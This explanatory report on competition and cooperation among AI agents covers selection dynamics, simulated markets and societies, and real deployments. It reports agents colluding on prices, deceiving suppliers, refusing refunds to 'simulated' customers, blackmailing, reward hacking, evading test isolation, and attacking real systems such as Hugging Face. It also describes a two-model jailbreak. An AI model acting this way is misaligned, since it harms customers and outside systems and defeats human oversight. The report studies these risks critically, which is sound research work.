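### What the agents could do instead of fighting

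The two experiments gave their agents very different ways out of a conflict.

| | Shared server | Nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| What they knew about their rivals at first | Nothing, not even that they existed | A profile that stressed how dangerous the rival was |
| Whether they could stop | Yes, by standing down or agreeing to a truce | They could pull back, but only surrender would end the game peacefully before the time limit |
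| Whether they could call a human | Yes, and some did | No, each model was the leader with the final say |

Payne's game therefore had no outcome like the truces that Mythos 5 reached. Both states could return to their starting positions, but the game would continue and one of them would still win on territory. The game cannot show whether the models would have accepted a settlement in which neither side lost.

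Agents on the server could ask for help, but an agent that stopped to wait for an answer left its task unfinished while its rivals carried on. TechRadar's *Why are paranoid Claude agents launching a turf war* notes that some agents asked for human intervention, while in other runs the conflict escalated. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents asked for help before attacking, or whether a person ever replied.

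In both experiments, agents also had to interpret harm without knowing its cause. A server agent mistook another's ordinary work for sabotage, and a state in Payne's game could not tell an accident from an attack. But the server agents had no reason at the start to think they had enemies, and they could discover their mistake. In the nuclear crises, each state already knew from its briefing that its rival was hostile.

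No model took part in both experiments, so these differences in design could explain much of the contrast between Mythos 5's truces and the nuclear strikes. Researchers could test this by adding two moves to Payne's game: a ceasefire, which would end the game in a draw if both sides accepted it, and a request for a human decision.

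## Populations of agents under selection

People who use agents can change the model those agents run on, which the agents on the shared server and in the nuclear crises could not do. A shop owner who hears that a neighbor's pricing agent earns more may switch to it, and a company that builds agents keeps the versions that do well and drops the rest. A strategy can spread through a market this way even if no agent learns. Biologists call this selection, and their mathematics for it also applies to software.

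### How a strategy spreads

Let xᵢ be the share of a population that uses strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff those users get, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy's share of the population grows if the strategy earns more than the average. The share grows faster if many agents already use the strategy, because there are more of them to copy. A strategy that earns less than the average loses share, even if its payoff is high.

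Suppose every agent plays ten-round prisoner's dilemma matches with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and uses either tit for tat or constant defection. Two tit for tat players cooperate in every round and get 10 × 3 = 30 each. When tit for tat meets a constant defector, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 5 + 9 = 14.

| | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
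|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection earns** | 14 | 10 |

If a share x of the population uses tit for tat and players meet at random, the average payoffs are

tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

constant defection: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit for tat earns more when 9 + 21x > 10 + 4x, which means x > 1/17, or about 5.9%. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

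Tit for tat takes over if its share of the population starts above 1/17 and dies out if it starts lower. For example, if each strategy's share is multiplied every generation by its payoff divided by the population's average payoff, tit for tat starting at 10% passes 50% in the 13th generation and 99% in the 20th. If it starts at 5%, it slowly disappears.

Longer matches lower the threshold. With n rounds it is 1/(2n − 3), so tit for tat needs a third of the population when matches last three rounds but only about 0.5% when they last 100. A few tit for tat players can also spread from below the threshold if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. In ten-round matches, they earn 9 against a defector and 21 more than that against each other. When they are rare, defectors earn about 10 per match, and tit for tat's average equals this if one in 21 of its matches is against another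 tit for tat player (9 + 21/21 = 10).

### Mixtures that last and mixtures that keep changing

Selection can preserve more than one strategy. In the earlier example, each of two vending machines earned $60 a day from drinks or $40 from snacks, but nothing if both sold the same thing. Suppose there are many such pairs, and a share x of all machines sells drinks. On average, drinks earn 60(1 − x) and snacks earn 40x, which are equal when x is 60%. If more owners than that choose drinks, snacks earn more and some owners switch back, so both strategies survive.

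Rock-paper-scissors never settles. Give each win 1 point, each loss −1 and each tie 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors. The average payoff is always zero, because one player's win is another's loss, so

dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r)

If 50% of agents play rock and 25% play each of the other moves, paper grows because it beats the most common move, and scissors shrinks because it loses to it. Rock starts to shrink once paper is more common than scissors. Scissors recovers once paper is more common than rock, and rock recovers once scissors is more common than paper. If r, p and s are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors, their growth rates are s − p, r − s and p − r. These add up to zero, which keeps the product r × p × s constant. The product starts at 1/32 here, but it would be 1/27 at an even three-way split,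 so the population circles the even split forever without reaching it.

In a small population, a rock-paper-scissors cycle can end by chance. If the last scissors player switches strategy, only rock and paper remain, and paper takes over. A single survey of market shares could also mislead, because a strategy that looks dominant may be about to lose ground to the one that beats it.

### When users copy each other's agents

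*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses selection to represent users choosing between AI assistants. Each language model first described a strategy in plain English and then translated it into code. Running code takes much less computation than asking a model for every move, so the populations could include hundreds of agents. People can also read the code before they use it.

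A version of the study presented in May 2026 used three small current models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers told each model to be either selfish or collective, using several synonyms for each, and collected 9,216 strategies for three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or contributes it. The contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share of the result.
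- In the collective risk game, each player keeps a point or spends it on preventing a disaster. If at least half of them spend it, everyone gets 2 points.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes a single or a double portion of a shared stock. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a single portion. If everyone takes a double portion even once, it is gone for good.

Each game lasted 20 rounds. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they could not communicate.

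Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction to be selfish or collective. In every generation, users played in randomly formed groups and then compared their results with those of one other user. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, user i copied user j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(πⱼ − πᵢ))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their payoffs. This makes copying very noisy. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one who did better by the whole length of the scale 73% of the time. Even so, small advantages can add up over the 2,000 generations of each run. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, with 0% as the worst possible total and 100% as the best.

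| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in all three games. They scored 23% in the collective risk game, slightly less than the 24% a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Such a group scores worst when 31 players contribute, because they give up their points but are one player short of preventing the disaster.

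Group size matters partly because a cooperator gets back less of its contribution in a larger group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a point gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. Retaliation is also less precise in a large group, because a player who sees only the total cannot punish a defector without hurting everyone else.

Small groups also give cooperators a better chance of meeting each other, as in the tit for tat example. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance that the other three are all collective too. In a group of 64, the chance is practically zero. When groups of cooperators form, they earn well and others copy them.

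The results cannot separate these explanations, because the public goods multiplier stayed at 2 while the groups grew. A test could raise the multiplier to 32 for groups of 64, so that contributors again got back half a point for each point they put in. According to the February version of the study, poor outcomes become more likely both when the relative benefit of cooperation falls and when populations grow.

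In the public goods game with large groups, as users copied the most successful strategies, 65% of them ended up with selfish ones written by GPT-5.4 Mini. These strategies produced almost the worst possible result when they made up most of a group, so they earned very little once they had spread.

Only the February version compares newer and older models. In it, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group when agents put their own gain first. This may be because newer models reason more before acting. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the non-reasoning model Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens in a public goods game, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* also found that groups with more reasoning models earned less together in repeated games.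 But these models differ in other ways too, so reasoning is only a possible explanation.

Willis and colleagues present their simulation as a way to identify risks, not as a forecast. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or find switching too much trouble, and real agents can often communicate or recognize each other. The main conclusion held when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective users. However, it raised welfare in the common-pool game with groups of four because it favored Gemini's strategies, which did well there even when they were selfish.

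### Training a model on what wins

A company can also apply selection within one model by having it write several versions of a message and training it on the version that customers prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each read two versions and chose the one they preferred.

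In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each person had thought of the two versions. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for deception and other problems. The untrained model would win 50% of comparisons against itself, so a win rate above 50% is a gain.

| Setting and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
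|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

All these results are for text feedback. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another, which makes them hard to compare. "Deceptive" here means misrepresenting the product in sales and spreading disinformation in the other two settings.

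Training had other undesirable effects. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric rose from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen. Social media posts that encouraged harmful behavior also became slightly more common. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The evidence is much stronger in some settings than in others. Qwen's social media disinformation nearly tripled, an increase of about 32 posts out of 1,024. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about three. El and Zou ran the check on these pitches three times, and in two of the runs the rate was the same before and after training.

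Deception also explains little of the gain in sales. If every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's gain of 5.9 percentage points. Llama's social media posts won more often even though their disinformation rate fell. Training may have taught the models to write more vividly and specifically, with invented details as a side effect. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

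Even if each gain is small, competition could spread the harm. A seller gains from training when its rival has not trained, but if both train equally, each wins half the time again, and customers see more misleading pitches from both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though El and Zou did not test how far it would go by having rival models keep training against each other.

Some of the results also held for real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But neither the participants nor the simulated audience could return a product, write a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize false claims, and repeated dealings would give them more chances to do so.

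The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people with age, income and similar data instead of biographies, training still made the messages more successful. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, populism rose by 19%, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by about 6%.

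### Does an arms race end with one winner?

When both sides keep improving, a strategy has to beat opponents that were built to beat its predecessors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

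GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and a search procedure kept the versions that fought best. Evolving against a single opponent produced narrow specialists. Taken together, the specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of 294 human-written warriors, but an average specialist could beat or tie only 27.9%.

In the main experiment, each new warrior had to fight earlier winners as well as the latest one. Warriors from later rounds did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors also came to fight in similar ways and get more similar results against these opponents, although their code did not become more alike.

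This tendency towards a single way of fighting was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. The fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. One of the best examples still lost to about 15% of the human-written warriors. The experiment's design also caused part of the slowdown within each run, because old winners never changed and so each new one made up a smaller share of the opponents.

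Warriors sometimes formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When Kumar and colleagues made new warriors fight up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, the number of these cycles fell by 77%. A company that tests its agent only against the current market leader might therefore keep returning to old weaknesses. Testing against older rivals would help only if some strategy can beat them all, and no strategy can do that in rock-paper-scissors.

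Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked how common such cycles are in games people actually play. They pictured a game's strategies arranged by strength, with the weakest at the bottom. The width at each level shows how many strategies of that strength beat each other in cycles. They proposed that this shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

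The proof that games like Go have very long cycles relies on unusual but legal strategies. Each player uses its early moves to signal an identification number. Once the players know each other's numbers, they look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. If they can exchange numbers before the result becomes inevitable, any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a very long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, while a cycle in Go can contain at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Strategies that lose on purpose are not very strong, so these cycles belong in the middle of the spinning top, among strategies of intermediate strength.

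Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, and found the shape in all of them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same shape in real-world chess.

The paper also simulates learning with a group of strategies. Each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that could beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies. Groups large enough to cover the different styles of play reached the strongest strategy in almost all the experiments. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no group was large enough to do so.

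These results apply to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rival sellers can both gain or both lose, so a market need not have the same shape. Even some games of pure rivalry lack that shape. In Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, better play requires mixing more and more strategies. Firms that split an advertising budget among cities face a similar problem, and selection might never leave them with one best plan.

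### When selection ends in takeover, coexistence or cycling

With only two strategies, the outcome usually depends on whether each can spread when almost everyone uses the other.

| Can A spread when rare? | Can B spread when rare? | Outcome | Example (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A takes over | Constant defection and constant cooperation |
| No | No | Depends on the starting shares | Tit for tat and constant defection |
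| Yes | Yes | Both survive | Selling drinks and selling snacks |

Endless cycling requires at least three strategies, each able to spread in a population that uses the one before it, and no available strategy that does well against all of them. Core War and the nine games suggest that cycles often become less common as players improve, but rock-paper-scissors and the Disc game show that this doesn't always happen.

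In Willis and colleagues' simulation, selfish agents came closest to taking over in large groups. Some collective users remained, perhaps because copying was noisy and the simulation occasionally changed a user's model or instruction at random. In the collective risk game, 80% of users ended up with selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini, so one company's model can spread along with a strategy.

When the outcome depends on each strategy's starting share of the population, a vendor's default settings could decide it. In the ten-round example, a vendor that supplied 6% of all agents and set them to play tit for tat could tip the whole population towards cooperation.

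The replicator equation only describes how existing strategies gain or lose users, so it cannot predict what happens when a company releases a model with a new strategy. A population that has settled may start changing again after such a release.

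## How well simulations predict deployed agents

Most evidence about language models so far comes from settings that researchers built. How far it applies to agents that work for real companies depends on how closely those settings match the ones where the agents work.

### What has to match

Suppose two agents in a simulation keep the price of phone chargers high, and a shop owner wonders whether her own pricing agent would do the same. The simulation is a good guide if six things are similar in both places:

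- the goal in the agents' instructions
- what the agents can see, such as how soon they learn about a rival's price cut
- the rivals they face
- the penalties for breaking a rule
- how long they keep meeting
- how the model behaves when it takes the situation to be real

One cartel in one simulated market shows that a model can form a cartel, even if the simulation is a poor match for deployment. Predicting how often a deployed model will form one requires a much closer match. The German gas stations are mildly encouraging, since their margins followed the pattern that simulations of learning sellers would suggest, but nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

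### Prompts and penalties

The prompt for Vending-Bench Arena threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Few shop owners would write such a threat, though they might well replace an agent that loses money. A result from one prompt may not hold if the wording changes slightly, as Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation request showed. Researchers could therefore test several prompts that a company might write and report the full range of results.

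Most simulations also leave out the law. If a year-long cartel earns a seller an extra $10,000 and the fine for price-fixing is $30,000, the expected fine exceeds the gain only when the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Adding a law to the simulation might therefore change little if the agents expected nobody to enforce it. Reputation could matter more, because a customer who feels cheated can stay away.

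These omissions tend to make simulated agents look worse than deployed ones, but a simulation can also understate the risks of deployment. In *The World that deleted itself*, the blogger reamby notes that researchers were watching the simulated society the post describes. In many real deployments, nobody is watching when an agent's behavior starts to change.

### Few runs and unusual rivals

Opus 5 colluded in all six July games. It may always collude, but a model that colludes in only 61% of games would still have about a 5% chance of colluding in all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the games were independent and that future games will resemble these six.

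Many experiments save effort by having copies of one model compete, but coordination may not carry over to new partners, as happened with the Q-learning sellers. Copies can still be the right test for some markets. If most shops in a city buy their agent from one vendor, two neighboring shops probably run the same model.

### When a model suspects a test

When a customer in Vending-Bench asked for a refund for a faulty item, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) concedes in the talk *Vending-Bench* that this is fair enough, because no real person loses money. But this reasoning means the test cannot show how Fable 5 would treat a real customer.

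However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Avoiding harm to real people would not explain this refusal, since the fraud was simulated. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easy a behavior is to detect, not how much harm it does. If so, Fable 5 could also lie and make price agreements when running a real business, where both would also be hard to detect.

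Simulation awareness, a model's recognition that its situation is a test, can bias results in either direction. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation to be simulated. Let mₛ be how often it misbehaves in those runs and mᵣ how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. Then

rate in the test = a·mₛ + (1 − a)·mᵣ

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and misbehaves 10% of the time in situations it classifies as real. If it is less careful when nobody can get hurt, and misbehaves in 30% of the tests it recognizes, the measured rate is 26%. If it behaves better when it detects that it may be graded, and misbehaves in only 2% of those tests, the measured rate is 3.6%. The tests overstate the 10% rate by a factor of 2.6 in the first case and understate it by a factor of about 2.8 in the second.

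Models do not always behave better when they notice that a scenario is artificial. According to Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain*, Claude Opus 4 noticed in one experiment that the scenario was contrived and chose to blackmail the user anyway.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made tests for reward hacking more realistic by giving system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments to an automated auditor. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to distinguish the tests from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

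Perhaps mₛ and mᵣ are about the same for reward hacking, or perhaps the more realistic material did not change how the models interpreted the situation. These were coding tests without rivals, so they are only indirect evidence about cartels.

A more direct approach is to ask the model. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes giving a model transcripts from benchmarks and ordinary use, asking how likely each is to be an evaluation, and identifying which features raise its estimate. Andon Labs could do this with Arena games to see whether cartels are more common in games with high estimates.

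A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic described a case in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an evaluation. Early in the run, the model recognized that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered. So even a perfect measurement of mᵣ would not fully predict what a deployed model does.

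### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely reported simulated society run for the startup Emergence AI. The simulation had five copies of a town, each with ten agents. Each of four towns used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Over 15 days the agents could talk, trade credits and vote on laws. They could also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. An agent that ran out of energy died.

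| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The crime counts for the single-model towns come from the news site SAN and Euronews (2026). In most of the confirmed deceptions, agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, so the town with no crime also had the most confirmed deceptions. That town's total excludes 11 deceptions that the agents had declared to be experiments.

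The company drew broad conclusions. Its co-creators wrote that agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically" over long periods (Fortune, 2026). Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the platform's makers consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. SAN went further, reporting that a perfectly aligned AI would "eventually unlearn its guardrails" among aggressive agents.

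The evidence for that last claim is three crimes in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, a rate of 0.04%. One of the two, Kade, committed all three. The Claude town had no crimes, and the difference may be real, since the ten agents there probably took many more actions. But three crimes by one agent in one run cannot show what aligned models do in general.

Grok's agents changed far more. They committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, whereas the Grok town's crime rate would have produced about 105. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a surrounding "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". The Grok town collapsed within four days, so its crime rate comes from a short period when agents were running out of energy. That shortage might have made them more aggressive whoever their neighbors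 were.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, while the third Gemini agent committed three. SAN reports that Flora and Mira had labeled each other romantic partners and reinforced each other's behavior. Because the town's ten agents could influence each other, they are not ten independent observations. Mira may also have known that the town was a simulation. It noticed that the live weather data did not fit the town's physical limits and tried to contact the researchers through billboards.

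Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each, without giving the number of repeats. They say the overall pattern was consistent. They acknowledge that they used cheaper models and that their results do not support statistical rankings or causal claims. Five reported runs are too few to test their suggestion that the first week can predict how a society will turn out.

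The study's checks on deception are a strength. An AI classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the researchers could confirm only 12 against the records. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such deals went through across all five towns, so counting offers would have greatly exaggerated how much vote buying took place.

The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the arson as "real realized harm", although it happened only in a simulation.

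### The September version

Emergence AI released a second experiment in September 2026, with seven worlds that ran for 16 days. This time the researchers also staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley relied on the company's account and quoted no independent expert.

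The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* adds that the Grok world again ended on the fourth day, after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. Similar collapses in two experiments are better evidence than one, though they could reflect something about this environment that Grok handles badly.

In the GPT-5.5 world, agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents in a shared world began writing wordy messages full of jargon. Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent, but these examples do not establish that. Both styles are hard for people to read, but shorter messages may just save effort, and jargon often develops in groups that have nothing to hide. To test for concealment, the researchers could tell some agents that humans were reading their messages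 and others that nobody was.

Comparing the seven worlds also cannot isolate the effect of a shock, because the worlds contained different models. Isolating it would require pairs of worlds with the same models, where only one world in each pair received the shock.

Different environments may also bring out different behavior. In a simulation Cognizant (2026) described in August, agents developed a shared ethical framework and wrote nearly 6,000 poems. The two Emergence World experiments show that agents can behave strangely and destructively without anyone asking them to. Researchers would need many runs of each world and several mixtures of models to show that one model is safer than another, or that a well-behaved model behaves worse among badly behaved ones.

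### Agents in real shops

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It was much less ruthless than the sellers in later simulations. According to Anthropic, Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soda that cost $15 online. At one point it also claimed that it would put on a blue blazer and a red tie and deliver products in person.

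Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes seven real vending machines, which used six models and sold over $14,000 of goods. None of the agents made a meaningful profit. One offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer paid $1,000 for $50,000 of credit. In almost all the deception Andon Labs found, agents invented things to please customers, such as a nonexistent pricing team. In the 2026 simulations, models lied mainly to suppliers, to save money.

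This contrast may be due to the models used rather than the presence of real customers. The machines ran models from 2025 or earlier, and Petersson says Andon Labs first noticed serious misconduct in the simulation with Opus 4.6, a later model. The customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents, often several times a day, which Andon Labs admits made the setting less realistic. A real deployment can therefore also be a poor guide to other deployments.

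Andon Labs has since given agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run, where they hired human staff. In the café, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost money and gave a customer a 99% discount. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was harder to manipulate and seemed to do better, but Petersson cautions that the two are hard to compare because Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about its opening.

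GPT-5.5 also defended the café's opening hours by arguing that the café made no sales outside them, although it had never opened at other times. A Q-learning seller in a simulated market can make the same mistake about a price it no longer tries once it has stopped experimenting, so in this case at least, a weakness seen in simulation also appeared in a real business.

These businesses provide almost no evidence about competition. Their agents dealt mostly with people, and worked with other agents only as colleagues. At one site, two agents worked under a third, the "CEO", for months without trying to overrule it. Such cooperation within a company doesn't show whether the same agents would form a cartel with a rival shop.

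### Continuing a real business in simulation

Andon Labs has tried to combine the two approaches by copying a real business, including the agent's history, and simulating what happens next. Petersson reports that agents are much less likely to recognize this kind of simulation, especially in the first few turns. Part of the evidence comes from asking the agents. In a demonstration, a copied shop agent said it was running a real store, but an agent's answer does not prove what it would assume while making a decision.

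Replaying situations from deployment lets researchers test rare events repeatedly. While running a real radio station, Gemini once agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Those refusals don't rule out occasional agreement, since a model that agrees 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row.

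Andon Labs could test a simulation by copying a real market just before a seller changes its price, then comparing the simulated rivals' reactions with the real rivals' reactions. The simulated rivals and customers would become less reliable as the simulation diverged from what happened in the real market.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that the attack took place on July 11–13 and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

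METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The evaluation was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them.

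These agents cooperated rather than competed, so their behavior is not evidence of how rivals treat each other. It does show that unsanctioned coordination can spread from a test to real systems. It also undermines the basic assumption that test runs are independent. If researchers run 1,200 agents that secretly share what they learn, the results may contain far less information than 1,200 independent runs would.

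The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor in Brussels, calls that framing anthropomorphic in a commentary published by VUB. The number of messages and the breach are worrying even without that framing.

### Testing the same agents in both settings

The most useful missing experiment would take agents from a simulated market and put them, with the same prompts and tools, in a real one. It could work like this:

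1. Researchers simulate a market with rival vending machines and publish their predictions for prices, price agreements and how long truces last.
2. They place the same agents in real machines in many separate buildings, with rivals based on different companies' models.
3. Staff monitor every message, cap prices and block any proposal to fix prices before a rival receives it, because a real cartel would harm customers and break the law.
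4. They repeat the simulation with the same cap and blocking, so that both settings have the same rules, and compare the results.

Blocking cartels would prevent the researchers from learning how long real ones last. They could still count how often agents proposed cartels and check whether prices rose without any agreement.

The number of markets needed depends on how large a difference they want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of simulated and real markets in which an agent proposes a cartel, a standard approximation for the number of markets in each setting is

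n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If agents propose cartels in 75% of simulated markets and 25% of real ones, researchers need 12 markets of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate in real markets is 50%, they need 55 of each. With two machines in every real market, they would need 24 machines in the first case and 110 in the second. Andon Labs had seven machines in August 2025.

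## Safety risks and the measures tested against them

Experiments with rival vending machines look mainly for price agreements, which harm customers. But agents can also do harm because they fail to agree. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal choose actions that do not fit together.
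- Conflict: agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of moving left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

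The turf war on Anthropic's shared server and the vending cartels are examples of two different risks, conflict and collusion. Sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense, so anything that helps agents cooperate may also help them collude.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. Four matter most when rivals meet repeatedly: private information, selection, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, and difficulty making believable promises. Letting agents bind themselves to promises such as truces solves the last problem but creates another, because they can then bind themselves to threats too.

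### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used pricing rules that together drove the price of a book about flies to $23.7 million. Testing each rule against a rival with a fixed price would not have revealed this spiral. If the rival stays at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes again, so a tester could have approved both rules.

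Agents can also combine abilities that are harmless separately. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get vulnerable code from two models: Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards had been bypassed. Each model alone produced the code less than 3% of the time. When the work was split between them, the success rate was 43%.

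*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, by constructing examples, that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone but form an unsafe system when they can send each other numbers. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

Developers still mostly test single agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson found only two examples of group tests in the reports that companies publish with new models: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. There is also little research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers that connected the two fields on the safety of groups.

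### When copies make the same mistake

Suppose 100 shops use pricing agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any day. If the mistakes are independent, one agent makes a mistake each day on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 agents are copies in exactly the same situation, they all make the mistake together, on average one day in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but a market can absorb one mistake much more easily than a hundred at once.

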